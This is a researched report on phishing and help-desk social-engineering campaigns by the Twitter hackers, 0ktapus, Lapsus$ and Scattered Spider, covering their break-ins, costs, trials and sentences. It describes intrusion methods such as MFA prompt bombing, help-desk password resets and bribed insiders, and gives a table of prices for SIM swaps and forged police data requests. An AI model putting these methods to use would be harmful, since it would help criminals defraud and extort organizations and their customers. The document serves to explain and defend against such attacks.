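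A warning also has to lead to action. At Twitter, many employees alerted the security team, but the callers still found others who gave in. Attackers can also make a warning outdated. Okta often saw the 2022 group target the same organization through several fake sites within hours. Krebs on Security (2020) described a gang of voice phishers who switched on each fake site only during a call, because many of the companies that register web addresses would act on a complaint only while the site was live.

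Callers also pick up jargon from failed calls, however, which raises their chance of success on later ones. If a caller starts with a 1 per cent chance of success per call and learns enough in the first 100 calls to reach 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 300 calls rises from 95 to over 99 per cent. The voice phishers of 2020 also preferred to call new hires, and often claimed to be new themselves, with fake LinkedIn profiles to support the story.

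The Twitter hackers also learned from their successes. The first credentials they stole gave them no control over users' accounts, but helped them find the employees whose credentials would give them that control.

Employees of the same company also share circumstances that make a deception more or less believable, such as the VPN trouble at Twitter, so an average across companies can mislead. Suppose 1.9 per cent of employees would give in at half of all companies and 0.1 per cent at the other half, for an average of 1 per cent. An attacker who made 300 attempts would almost certainly succeed at a company in the first half but would have only a 26 per cent chance at one in the second. The average chance of success would be about 63 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the rate were 1 per cent everywhere. An attacker who does not mind which company gives way can move on to a weaker one,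 as the 2022 group could with more than a hundred to choose from.

### A login that a fake page cannot copy

The chance that a phishing attempt works is *p* = *d* × *s*, where *d* is the chance that the employee gives in and *s* is the chance that what the attacker collects is enough to log in. Training and warnings reduce *d*. With a password and a texted code, *s* can be close to 1 as long as the attacker uses the code before it expires. For this reason, the voice phishers of 2020 usually worked in pairs, one talking to the employee while the other logged in.

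Phishing-resistant authentication reduces *s* instead, because a fake page captures nothing usable from a hardware key. If *s* is zero, *p* is also zero, and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0 for any number of attempts. At Cloudflare *d* was about 4 per cent, but none of the three stolen passwords got the attackers in. That is only three cases, but Google said in July 2018 that nobody had successfully phished the work accounts of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring hardware keys.

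The Cyber Safety Review Board, which included 0ktapus among the groups it studied, urged organizations to replace texted and spoken codes with phishing-resistant logins. It acknowledged that many organizations found stronger methods hard to fit into their work. A basic security key cost only about $20 in 2020, but Allison Nixon of the investigations firm Unit 221B told Krebs on Security that many companies would probably balk at buying one for every employee.

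Hardware keys protect against fake login pages, but attackers have other ways in. The page that Cloudflare's employees saw was also set up to download a remote-access program. If an employee installs such a program, the attacker can work from a computer where the employee is already logged in. None of Cloudflare's employees reached that step, and the company said its security software would have blocked the installation.

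Security keys also don't stop bribed insiders, who can log in with a genuine key and pass on the access, or callers who persuade the help desk to reset a login or enrol a new device. A caller's chance of success depends on how carefully help desk staff check identities, and a caller who fails with one employee can ring again and try another.

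## Lapsus$, 2021 to 2022

Lapsus$ was a small, loosely organized group that broke into companies, stole their data and threatened to publish it. The Cyber Safety Review Board counts dozens of well-known companies and government agencies among its targets. Its members deceived employees, as the Twitter and Twilio attackers did, and also bribed insiders, hijacked phone numbers and bought stolen logins. There is more evidence about them than about most criminals because they boasted in public, an enemy leaked a week of their private chats, and an English jury later heard the case against two teenagers whom prosecutors called the group's "key players".

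For its review, the board interviewed or received written answers from nearly 40 organizations and individuals. It could not compel testimony, and some known victims declined to take part. It also did not try to determine which attacks Lapsus$ itself had carried out, because members worked with several groups. Many of its findings therefore describe Lapsus$ and similar groups together.

### A criminal group with an audience

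Researchers began tracking Lapsus$ between September and December 2021, although some found people using the name on forums as early as June. By some accounts the group grew out of Cyberteam, a Portuguese-speaking group that had defaced websites and published politicians' personal details in Brazil, and Recursion Team, which specialized in SIM swaps and hoax emergency calls. That origin would explain why the eight to ten known members lived mainly in Britain and Brazil. The board received no evidence that Lapsus$ worked for a state.

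Most extortion groups negotiate in private, but Lapsus$ ran a public Telegram channel, where it published stolen data, advertised for insiders, threatened victims and held polls on whom to attack next. The channel had more than 40,000 followers, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Krebs on Security also obtained leaked chats from private channels that only seven core members could use. The leaker ran a website for publishing people's personal details and had fallen out with the group's leader, a British 17-year-old. The leaker had a motive to embarrass Lapsus$, but T-Mobile, the phone company that features most in the chats, confirmed that an intruder had used stolen credentials to enter its systems.

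In the chats, the members disagreed about their goals. Several wanted to hijack wealthy people's phone numbers and steal their money. The leader wanted source code, the human-readable text of a company's software. He dismissed administrator access to a multi-billion-dollar company because it had no source code.

### Brazil's health ministry, December 2021

The group's first widely reported attack was also one of its most destructive. In December 2021 it disabled the website of Brazil's Ministry of Health and several internal systems, including those for the ministry's immunization programme and digital vaccination certificates. According to reports the board collected, the attackers stole and deleted 50 terabytes of data, including the country's database of Covid-19 vaccinations. The exact amount is uncertain because the board's list of damage combines press reports, victims' disclosures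 and attackers' own claims.

Lapsus$ may have attacked Brazil's Ministry of Health for more than money. Publicly visible chats contained radical opposition to the country's pandemic policies, which the Cyber Safety Review Board considers a possible reason for choosing the ministry. Deleting data also put pressure on victims, because the damage was usually done before anyone noticed the intruders. At another organization, Lapsus$ took over a screen-sharing session and deleted resources while the staff watched.

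The next 15 victims were all in Latin America or Portugal, according to the security firm Flashpoint. The group then turned to large technology companies.

### Okta, January 2022: a contractor's computer

Thousands of companies use Okta's login service, which makes it an attractive way to reach other targets. Some of Okta's customer-support workers were contractors from Sitel, an outsourcing company. Lapsus$ used compromised credentials to get into Sitel's network days before it reached Okta's systems, according to documents obtained by TechCrunch and summarized in *Lapsus$ found a spreadsheet of passwords as they breached Okta, documents show* (Dissent, 2022).

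IT Pro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation* recounts the intruders' next steps from a leaked timeline by Mandiant, the firm that Sitel hired to investigate. They downloaded publicly available hacking tools from the web, switched off the security software, collected passwords from Sitel's machines and used them to gain broader access.

Late on 20 January, someone tried to take over a Sitel support engineer's Okta account by adding a new password from an unfamiliar location. The engineer did not accept the MFA request, so the login failed. The attempt triggered an alert, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes later, according to Okta's (2022) first detailed report.

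The engineer's computer was already logged in to Okta, so controlling it remotely gave the intruder the engineer's access without a new login or another MFA request. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop its owner had left open in a coffee shop.

The intruder was limited by the permissions of the support engineer, who could not create or delete users or download customer databases. In its final findings, Okta (2022) reported that the intruder controlled the computer for 25 minutes on 21 January and opened the accounts of two customer companies. The intruder also looked at some internal messages and support tickets, but failed to reset any passwords or MFA settings.

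Okta at first said that the intrusion might have affected as many as 366 customers, a worst case that counted every customer whose account any Sitel support worker had opened over five days. The lower number came from a forensic firm that Okta had hired, and Okta had an interest in that number. But it gave the firm's report to the customers it had originally warned, along with records they could check themselves.

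Okta was much slower to tell those customers. It alerted Sitel on 21 January, received a summary of Sitel's investigation on 17 March and still had not warned anyone when Lapsus$ published screenshots on 22 March. Okta later admitted it should have acted faster on the summary and stopped using Sitel.

The leaked timeline mentions a spreadsheet that seemed to contain Sitel's administrator passwords. VentureBeat's *Okta says document appears to be part of report on Lapsus$ breach* reports that Okta did not dispute that the timeline was genuine. But Sitel denied that the spreadsheet held any passwords, according to Bournemouth University CERT's *Sitel on Okta breach*. The board's example of administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet relies on press coverage of this intrusion, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

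### Nvidia, February 2022: blackmail over graphics cards

Nvidia, the chip designer, allowed only approved devices to connect to its VPN, and software on each device let the company monitor and control it. Lapsus$ wrote on Telegram that it had enrolled a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, as if it were an employee's device, and had connected through that.

Enrolment also gave Nvidia some control over the intruders' machine. Lapsus$ said that the company connected to it and encrypted the stolen data, but that the group had kept a backup. Nvidia declined to comment to Krebs on Security, so this account comes only from the attackers.

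Lapsus$ made unusual demands of Nvidia. It threatened to release the company's confidential data unless Nvidia removed a limit on mining cryptocurrency with its graphics cards. It also demanded that Nvidia open-source the software that runs the cards. When the blackmail failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The board could not establish whether anyone bought it.

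The group said it had taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia, and it released about 150 gigabytes. The release included two code-signing certificates, which software makers use to prove that a program comes from them. Criminals who had not broken into Nvidia later used the certificates to sign malware.

In January, a month before the attack on Nvidia, police first arrested the two teenagers who later stood trial, according to SC Media's *Teen Lapsus$ hackers found guilty of high-profile cyberattacks*.

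### Uber, September 2022: one contractor and many prompts

Arion Kurtaj, one of the two, was on bail again by September 2022 after a second arrest in March. Prosecutors described his next attacks as a solo spree. He first accessed the information of about 5,000 customers of Revolut, a financial technology company, and attacked Uber two days later, according to SHINE's *Lapsus$ hacker who targeted Uber and Grand Theft Auto maker indefinitely detained*.

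The attack on Uber began with a contractor whose personal device had been infected with malware. Uber's *Security update* (2022) explains that the attacker had probably bought the contractor's work password from criminals. MFA initially blocked the login, but the attacker kept trying. Each attempt sent the contractor another request for approval, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

The arithmetic of repeated calls also applies to repeated prompts sent to one person. If someone would approve an unexpected request one time in 20, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one approval in 20 requests would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The decisions are not independent, because a tired or annoyed person may become more willing to approve a request, or may report the problem.

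Once inside, the attacker found a shared network folder with scripts that contained an administrator's credentials, according to KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022). Screenshots that then spread online showed Uber's cloud services, login system and security tools. Uber did not mention the scripts when it described the breach. It said only that the attacker had accessed several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions through them.

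The attacker announced the break-in on a company-wide chat channel and made some internal websites display a graphic image. Uber found that the attacker had downloaded internal messages and some invoice information. It saw no sign of access to the systems that ran its apps or to the databases of customers' payment details and trips. Its public services kept running. Prosecutors put the damage at nearly $3 million.

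### Rockstar Games, September 2022: an attack from a hotel room

Kurtaj next broke into Rockstar Games, the maker of the *Grand Theft Auto* series, while living in a Travelodge hotel under police protection. Officers had confiscated his laptop. BBC's *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order* reports that the jury heard he used an Amazon Fire Stick (a small video-streaming device), the hotel television and a mobile phone. Such equipment can be enough to use a company's cloud services, because they run on other people's machines.

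He took 90 video clips of the unreleased *Grand Theft Auto VI*. On Rockstar's internal chat system, he threatened to start releasing the game's source code unless the company contacted him within 24 hours. He then posted the clips and source code on a forum. Rockstar told the court that recovering from the attack cost it $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time. The defence argued that the leak had done no serious harm, because people watched the game's official trailer 128 million times in four days.

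### The toolkit and its prices

The group could buy most of what it needed, and some of it was free. The prices below, from the board and Krebs on Security, are a mix of offers, advertisements and reported payments.

| Method | What it provided | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or session token from a criminal shop | An employee's account | Often a few dollars |
| SIM swap by a bribed shop worker | The victim's calls and texted codes | As little as $500 to $1,000 |
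| Bribed insider at a phone company | SIM swaps from inside | Offers of up to $20,000 a week |
| Forged emergency request from "police" | A customer's private data | $100 to $250 per request |
| Passwords and keys left in chats, scripts and documents | Wider rights inside a network | Nothing, once inside |

Logins were the easiest part for Lapsus$ to get. In the chats, one member planned to buy access to an outsourcing company called Iqor as soon as a Russian shop restocked its logins, which it did every three or four days. Some stolen credentials also stayed valid for years. Lapsus$ got into Globant, a software consultancy, with a stolen access token that was five years old, and published 70 gigabytes of the company's data, including customers' source code.

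The forged requests worked because they came from real police email accounts that criminals had hacked. A founder of Recursion Team, then 14, advertised forged requests as a service in April 2021. Researchers told the board they were tracking at least 112 internet domains, some belonging to police agencies, that attackers had used to send such requests. Some Lapsus$ members used the information they obtained to take over people's online accounts and look for private photographs to extort them with.

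Lapsus$ found it harder to get a company to accept a new device than to buy a password. If a VPN admitted only enrolled computers, the group had to persuade an employee to enrol one of the group's machines. One member, who spoke fluent Arabic, impersonated an employee of a Middle Eastern airline on a call, but the group never managed to enrol its devices there.

Researchers saw no zero-days in the Lapsus$ attacks. Rob Joyce, a member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, called the techniques "low-cost, scalable, and repeatable" in *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023). Besides persuading people, the group exploited Active Directory in an estimated 40 to 60 per cent of its break-ins.

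Active Directory is valuable to an intruder partly because it holds scrambled versions of every user's password. The board found that companies had sometimes left it unpatched or set it up badly, either of which gave intruders an opening. Free tools could carry out much of the attack, but the intruder still had to know which tool to use and recognize a useful result.

The members also automated some tasks. The leader told the others that he had access to T-Mobile's source code repositories, and about 12 hours later he posted a screenshot of a script that had copied more than 30,000 of them.

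### "Advanced persistent teenagers"

Security companies call patient, usually state-sponsored hackers "advanced persistent threats". An executive whose organization had recently dealt with Lapsus$ suggested "advanced persistent teenagers" instead. The executive thought the group succeeded because its members kept trying until someone let them in. They would pester a few employees for access, read the company's onboarding documents, register their own device for MFA and copy whatever they could. "They put together an approach that industry thought suboptimal and unlikely," the executive told Krebs on Security.

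This is one anonymous person's impression of one case, but the leaked chats support much of it. Whenever T-Mobile or an employee cut off an account Lapsus$ was using, the group found or bought another. T-Mobile had about 75,000 employees, so blocking one account barely reduced the number the group could target.

Lapsus$'s persistence did not always work. The group spent days asking Iqor's support staff to remove or change the MFA on accounts whose passwords it had already bought. The staff repeatedly refused or insisted that the request come from an authorized device, and Lapsus$ eventually gave up. Any one of those employees could have let the group in, so Iqor's success depended on all of them following the same rule.

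Amit Yoran told Congress that Lapsus$ had needed only $25,000, and these prices allow a rough check of that figure. It would pay for 25 to 50 SIM swaps at $500 to $1,000 each, or for a large number of stolen logins, but it would cover little more than a week of the largest bribe that Lapsus$ offered. The figure is plausible for a group that mostly bought logins and did its own work, though it is Yoran's estimate and not an audited budget.

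It also leaves out the time the members had spent learning. A researcher told the board that one of them was posting about breaking into networks at age 11 or 12. The board described the attackers as combining simple methods with advanced technical knowledge, and thought they understood their targets' businesses remarkably well.

### Lost access, refused requests and missing ransoms

Lapsus$ lost some of its best opportunities by boasting. In March 2022, while it was still downloading Microsoft's source code, it announced that it had broken into the company. Microsoft cut off its access before the download finished. The group was copying the collections of code in alphabetical order, so it got only those near the start of the alphabet, including code for Azure, Bing and Cortana. It still published 37 gigabytes from more than 250 projects.

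On 19 March, Lapsus$ reached a T-Mobile tool for managing customers' accounts, and the leader looked up phone accounts belonging to the FBI and the Defense Department. Those accounts required extra checks before anyone could change them, and the board reports that this protection stopped the attempt to take them over. In the chats, the other members, who wanted to hijack rich people's numbers, begged the leader not to waste their access on government accounts. He ended the argument by disconnecting from T-Mobile's network.

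T-Mobile said the systems the intruder entered held no customer or government information. That is hard to reconcile with screenshots of the group's leader searching for government customers in T-Mobile's account-management tool. The company also said it had no evidence that the intruder had obtained anything of value, although the group had copied its source code.

Lapsus$ later lost that code. Its members kept stolen data on a rented cloud server so that police would find nothing on their own devices. One of them then reported that the FBI had seized the server, and nobody had made a backup. They tried to download T-Mobile's code again, but the access token stopped working. The leader guessed that a security system had detected them copying 30,000 collections of code four times in a day.

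It is unclear whether the extortion made any money. The FBI told the board that it had found no evidence of ransom payments to Lapsus$ and knew of no sales of stolen data, but it could not rule out secret payments. Other experts said they had seen some victims pay. Both could be right if companies paid without telling the police, but the board did not publish names or amounts that would confirm this.

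According to court evidence, hackers demanded $4 million from the British telecommunications companies BT and EE in August 2021, but the companies did not pay. The hackers also sent threatening text messages to 26,000 EE customers. Members stole cryptocurrency from individuals, but the total is unknown, partly because the hackers never gave police the passwords to the seized digital wallets. The known cost to victims was much higher than any proven ransom. According to the BBC, the attacks cost companies including Uber, Nvidia and Rockstar nearly $10 million.

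The board found that organizations with several mature layers of defence resisted these groups best.

### The arrests, the trial and the court's orders

British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 on 24 March 2022 and released them while the investigation continued. Less than a week later, Lapsus$ said it was "back from vacation" and published data from Globant. On 1 April police charged two teenagers. After the attacks on Uber and Rockstar, officers arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire on 22 September, and Brazilian police arrested a suspected member in October. The FBI last observed Lapsus$ activity in September 2022 and thought the arrests had probably caused the group's decline, though later groups revived the name.

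Kurtaj and a 17-year-old, whom the press may not name for legal reasons, went on trial at Southwark Crown Court in London in the summer of 2023. Psychiatrists had found Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit to stand trial, so the jury had to decide whether he had carried out the alleged acts, not whether he had criminal intent. LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023) reports that on 23 August the jury unanimously found he had committed all 12 alleged offences. Six were computer offences, three were blackmail, two were fraud and one was refusing to give police his phone password. The finding was not an ordinary criminal conviction, although some news reports called it one.

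The jury convicted the 17-year-old of fraud, blackmail and a computer offence. It acquitted him of another computer charge and of blackmailing BT. He had already pleaded guilty to one further count of fraud and one computer offence.

Prosecutors presented Kurtaj as highly intelligent and competent, while his barrister, David Miller, asked the jury whether someone with his psychological condition and limited education could really be a "genius". At sentencing, the judge thought his skill at getting into computers still made him a high risk to the public. The prosecution and defence each had an interest in their description, and the attacks fit neither extreme. Kurtaj got into Uber with a purchased password and repeated login requests, but he also knew how to use the access once he had it.

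At Guildford Crown Court on 21 December 2023, the judge gave Kurtaj an indefinite hospital order, which keeps him in a secure hospital for life unless doctors decide that he is no longer dangerous. She found that he was still fixated on hacking and likely to offend again, according to The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023). A mental health assessment had recorded that he intended to return to cybercrime as soon as possible.

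City of London Police said the 17-year-old received a youth rehabilitation order with 18 months of supervision, including intensive supervision for the first three months. The court also banned him from using VPNs. His sentence took into account his stalking and harassment of two young women, to which he had pleaded guilty in a youth court.

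## Scattered Spider, 2023 to 2026: casinos, retailers and Transport for London

Thalha Jubair was 17 when a London jury convicted him over Lapsus$ in 2023, and the press could not name him because of his age. The next summer he and another teenager, Owen Flowers, broke into the systems of Transport for London (TfL), the authority that runs most of the capital's public transport. The National Crime Agency describes both as members of Scattered Spider. In 2022, hackers from that loose network texted employees links to fake login pages. From 2023 their best-known method was to phone a company's IT help desk and pose as an employee who could not log in.

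### Why a help desk lets strangers in

The callers who broke into Twitter in 2020 had posed as the help desk and phoned employees. Scattered Spider called the help desk instead, posing as employees. An employee who gets an unexpected call from "IT" may find it odd and report it, but help desk staff routinely take calls from strangers who have forgotten a password or lost the phone that approves their logins.

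An employee who is locked out cannot prove who they are by logging in, so the help desk must rely on weaker evidence, such as a staff number, a date of birth or a manager's name. An impostor can often find or buy these details. A successful call can also get around even strong MFA, because the help desk can register the caller's phone as the new second factor.

Stricter help-desk checks mostly inconvenience genuine employees. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 genuine reset requests a week and one from an impostor, and a stricter check stops 90 per cent of impostors but also turns away 5 per cent of genuine callers. Over ten weeks, the check would stop nine impostors and turn away 500 employees, who could not work until someone restored their access. Managers would soon hear from those employees, but might never learn about the break-ins the check had prevented.

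A caller who gets past the stricter check only one time in ten still has a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent calls. Iqor's support staff had defeated Lapsus$ by accepting requests only from an authorized device, however convincing the caller sounded.

The callers were also experienced. Many of the group's core members were recruited from gaming platforms in their early teens and had practiced social engineering for years, according to Krebs. Some learned by targeting phone companies. In the second half of 2022, three SIM-swapping groups broke into T-Mobile's network more than 100 times by phishing its employees. US prosecutors say Jubair helped run Star Chat, the most active of the three (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*).

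### The casinos, September 2023

A British 17-year-old told reporters that the attack on MGM Resorts began with a call to a tech support worker, who reset the password of an employee's account. The teenager gave these interviews while MGM was still trying to remove the intruders, as Krebs recounts, and no court has tested the claim. The attack soon brought MGM's Las Vegas casinos to a standstill.

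The attackers needed more than a reset password to do that. ALPHV, a Russian ransomware group also known as BlackCat, claimed credit for the attack and said it had locked more than 100 of the company's host machines, each of which can run many servers. Groups like ALPHV maintain the malware, a website for publishing stolen data and a system for collecting payments, and let partners use them in exchange for a share of the ransom. The young callers therefore did not have to write ransomware or build an extortion business. They contributed their ability to sound like an American colleague on the phone, which was much harder for Russian-speaking criminals.

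In a regulatory filing that October, MGM estimated that the attack had reduced earnings at its resorts by about $100 million. The company had spent less than $10 million on one-off costs such as technical and legal advice, so lost business accounted for most of the damage. MGM expected its insurance to cover the losses.

Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, had disclosed a break-in in mid-September. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the intruders had deceived an outside IT support company and copied the database of its loyalty programme, which included many members' driving licence and Social Security numbers. Its casinos and hotels kept running. Caesars said it had taken steps to get the thieves to delete the data but could not guarantee that they had. The filing did not mention a ransom, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Caesars had paid about $15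 million, roughly half of what the hackers had demanded.

MGM lost money because its systems stopped working, whereas Caesars paid over stolen data and kept operating, so these figures do not prove that Caesars saved $85 million by paying. Ransoms can also fund later attacks. Allison Nixon, the Unit 221B researcher, said that Jubair and Flowers had considerable resources and that victims' payments went back into the enterprise, according to CyberScoop's *Leading members of Scattered Spider sentenced in UK to 66 months*.

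### Marks & Spencer and Co-op, 2025

In April 2025 intruders broke into two large British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op. In July M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got into its systems through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. He linked the attack to DragonForce, another ransomware group, so English-speaking callers may again have worked with a malware supplier. Norman refused to say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

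The attackers locked some of M&S's systems. The company stopped taking orders through its website and app for more than six weeks, and some of its shops ran short of food. In May it estimated that the attack would reduce its annual operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and savings. In its accounts for the following half-year, a £100 million insurance payment almost exactly offset the direct costs of the attack but did not make up for all the lost sales.

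Co-op shut down parts of its network before the intruders could lock it, but they had already copied the names and contact details of all 6.5 million members. The shutdown disrupted ordering and deliveries, which left gaps on shelves. Co-op estimated that the attack reduced its sales by £206 million and its profit by £80 million in the first half of 2025.

Co-op's quick shutdown was expensive, but it probably spared the company the long job of rebuilding locked systems. Co-op also lost less than M&S partly because its business is different. M&S sells a large share of its clothing online, while most of Co-op's food sales are in small local shops, which could stay open. Co-op might therefore have lost less even if both companies had responded the same way.

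These hackers may not have been involved in the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover later that year. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility, but *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US* (Muncaster, 2026) mentions a more recent report that the claim was false.

### Four days inside Transport for London

The evidence about the TfL attack is unusually good because the attackers recorded themselves. Police found videos on Flowers's laptop of Jubair moving through TfL's systems and recovered Telegram messages between the two. Some other details come from investigators' briefings and reporters who attended the sentencing.

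Jubair and Flowers started with parts of TfL employees' credentials, which they had obtained from well-known criminal marketplaces and forums. A senior National Crime Agency officer told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that they then used social engineering to request an MFA reset, succeeding after several failed attempts. Graphic Online's *Teen hackers who live streamed cyber-attack on TfL jailed* reports that they called a help-desk worker, impersonated an employee and persuaded the worker to reset that employee's password. They may have needed both resets.

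Jubair and Flowers got into TfL's systems at about five in the afternoon on Saturday 31 August 2024, choosing a weekend so that staff would be less likely to notice. Over the next few days they worked for up to 16 hours at a time, Jubair from his parents' flat in east London and Flowers from his grandmother's home in the West Midlands, according to Shepparton News' *UK hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack*. Jubair streamed the attack to a small audience of other enthusiasts. The two hackers searched TfL's customer database for celebrities and then tried to access people's banking details.

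Eastern Eye's *Teen hackers who nearly crippled London transport jailed after £29m cyberattack* reports that they eventually gained the highest level of administrator access, which prosecutors called the "keys to the kingdom". With it, they could have locked employees out or shut down large parts of the network. In *R v Flowers and Jubair Sentencing Remarks* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), Mr Justice Turner found that they had combined social engineering with sophisticated software and had covered their tracks. They got in with a bought login and a persuasive call, but they needed technical knowledge to take control of the network.

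TfL reported suspicious activity on 1 September. Some accounts say TfL's own defenders noticed it first, but Graphic Online credits a warning from the National Crime Agency. TfL logged out all its staff, cut off every form of remote access and finally disconnected its systems from the internet. These measures, which the judge called "extreme and desperate", ended the intrusion.

TfL's executives had practised for such an emergency in a large exercise in June 2023. Shashi Verma, the chief technology officer, said it had helped them establish who could take which decisions and when. He also told the London Assembly (2026), the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, that the response was so hard to manage because even after ten days an organization cannot know whether such an incident is over.

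Trains and buses kept running, but the National Crime Agency counted 148 TfL systems that stopped working. Disabled passengers temporarily could not book Dial-a-Ride, and travellers lost live Tube information. TfL stopped accepting applications for discount travel cards until November. Some people entitled to discounted or free travel had to pay full fares and claim the money back, which the London Assembly found caused hardship. Staff at the Greater London Authority, which shared some of TfL's IT, went without core systems for up to a year.

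Every TfL employee had to visit an office to have their password reset. After intruders had held administrator access, TfL could no longer rely on a password or a phone call to identify its staff. The National Crime Agency put the number of employees at 28,000 in June 2026 and 27,000 in July. TfL's *Finance Report* (2025) counted 27,654 people at the start of February 2025, including agency staff, which could explain both figures.

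The data theft was also far larger than it first appeared. In September 2024 TfL warned about 5,000 customers that the intruders might have seen their bank details. The BBC later examined the stolen database and concluded that it covered almost 10 million people, according to SC Media UK's *Toll of Transport for London hack reaches nearly 10M*. TfL had emailed more than 7 million customers, but recipients opened only 58 per cent of the emails. Criminals were still sharing the database in 2026.

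### What the attack cost, and what it might have cost

News reports give the cost to TfL as either £29 million or £39 million. The difference appears to be lost income.

| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About £25 million | Repairs, without new protection against similar attacks | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary |
| £29 million | Losses and recovery costs | National Crime Agency |
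| £32 million | Effect on TfL's operating result up to 1 February 2025 | TfL |
| £39 million | The £29 million plus £10 million in lost income | Infosecurity Magazine |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that TfL claimed the £10 million in addition to the other costs, but Graphic Online reports that TfL revised its figure down from £39 million to £29 million. Both could be right if the revision removed the lost income. Eastern Eye says the £29 million included strengthening TfL's defences, which might account for the £4 million difference between that figure and the judge's.

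By late 2024, TfL had put the financial impact of the attack at more than £30 million, including £5 million spent on incident response, investigation and security measures, according to Computer Weekly's *TfL cyber attack cost over £30m to date*.

Prosecutors also gave a much larger figure, £56 billion, as an upper estimate of the damage to the British economy if the two had shut down the transport network. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had some evidence that they were considering this, because they had discussed a plan to "nuke access" in their chats. But the CPS acknowledges in *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* that only the two knew their ultimate aim. The judge called the estimate "highly speculative" because it relied on consequences that "neither occurred nor were intended".

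Although that figure was rejected, there was evidence of a real risk. Both men admitted being reckless about causing serious damage to human welfare, and prosecutors said the pair could have shut TfL down completely. TfL's decision to disconnect, rather than any limit on the intruders' access, appears to have prevented worse disruption.

### Two hospital systems and a pair of equal sentences

Within days, Flowers moved on to two non-profit US healthcare providers, SSM Health and Sutter Health. He threatened to lock their systems, although he acknowledged in a chat that this "might kill some 90yr old on life support". Police arrested him at home on 6 September 2024 while he was carrying out the attacks.

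The National Crime Agency said Flowers had "infiltrated and damaged" the two networks, but the judge found that the arrest had stopped him before he could do substantive damage or steal sensitive data. The judge also considered these break-ins much less advanced than the one at TfL.

Flowers was already on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies when he attacked TfL, and he was still under investigation for them in July 2026. He had no previous convictions. In October 2023 police had visited him about hoax emergency calls and offered him a programme meant to steer him towards legal work with computers, but he declined.

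Jubair had 22 previous convictions, for offences that began when he was 14. He attacked TfL while still serving his 18-month youth rehabilitation order from the Lapsus$ case. His lawyers argued that older criminals had in effect groomed a lonely and suicidal teenager.

Flowers and Jubair both pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026, the day their trial was due to begin. On 16 July the judge sentenced each of them to five and a half years. The maximum for the TfL offence was 14 years, and the judge started at six for both men. He reduced Flowers's term to five and a half years, mainly because of his age, and then to four years and eight months for his guilty plea, before adding ten months for the hospital attacks. He raised Jubair's term to six and a half years because Jubair had offended while subject to a court order, then reduced it to five and a half for his guilty plea.

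The judge decided that "selfish bravado" had been their main motive for attacking TfL, but that does not rule out money as a motive in other cases. Police seized cryptocurrency worth about £1 million, and US prosecutors accuse Jubair of taking part in extortion on a much larger scale.

### The American charges and the other prosecutions

In charges made public in September 2025, US prosecutors alleged that Jubair and other members of Scattered Spider had carried out 120 network intrusions since May 2022. They said that the victims included 47 US entities and that ransom payments totaled at least $115 million. They also connected Jubair with an attack on the US federal court system in January 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations.

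According to the complaint, two financial firms paid Jubair $25 million and $36.2 million in bitcoin between June and November 2023. If the alleged $115 million total includes both payments, they make up more than half of it. A few large ransoms could therefore have made the group rich even if most victims refused to pay.

A takeaway order gave investigators an important lead. Jubair paid for the meal with gift vouchers bought with funds from a cryptocurrency wallet that police had already linked to Scattered Spider, according to US court filings described in Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*.

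Other cases have produced convictions. Noah Urban, a 20-year-old from Florida, received ten years in a US prison in August 2025 for wire fraud and conspiracy, and the court ordered him to pay $13 million in restitution. Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Britain, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft over the 2022 text-message campaign. The court scheduled his sentencing for 2 October. Three men indicted with him still faced charges in June.

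Finnish police arrested Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old American and Estonian citizen, in April 2026, and Finland extradited him to the United States in June. In charges that remain unproven, prosecutors accuse him of helping to break into a luxury jewellery retailer and demand $8 million. The company did not pay, but according to the Justice Department it still lost more than $2 million.

British police had arrested Jubair and Flowers in July 2025 on suspicion of involvement in the attacks on M&S, Co-op and Harrods. A year later, prosecutors had not charged anyone over those attacks, according to The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years*. The TfL convictions therefore do not establish who attacked the retailers.

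### Whether the arrests broke the group

The National Crime Agency says its action against Jubair and Flowers "effectively halted the group's criminal activity", although other criminals may keep using the name. It cites Microsoft's assessment that the arrests materially degraded the group's ability to operate. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, the company that named Scattered Spider, told CyberScoop that when police arrested Jubair in September 2025, he was one of the four main people CrowdStrike associated with the group. If the group depended on so few people, losing one or two could well have done lasting damage.

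The FBI was less optimistic on the day of the sentencing. It praised the British investigation but wrote on LinkedIn that members of Scattered Spider "continue to victimize organizations around the world". It named no recent victims, so its statement is hard to compare with the British one. The two agencies may also have been counting different people.

The attacks of 2025 are only a partial test. Flowers's arrest over TfL in September 2024 did not end help-desk fraud, since the attacks on the British retailers came seven months later. Krebs reported in November 2025 that Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters was still publicly extorting dozens of large corporations after that September's arrests. But much of that extortion relied on thefts from Salesforce customers that had begun in May, so the thefts are weak evidence of what the remaining hackers could do without Jubair and Flowers.

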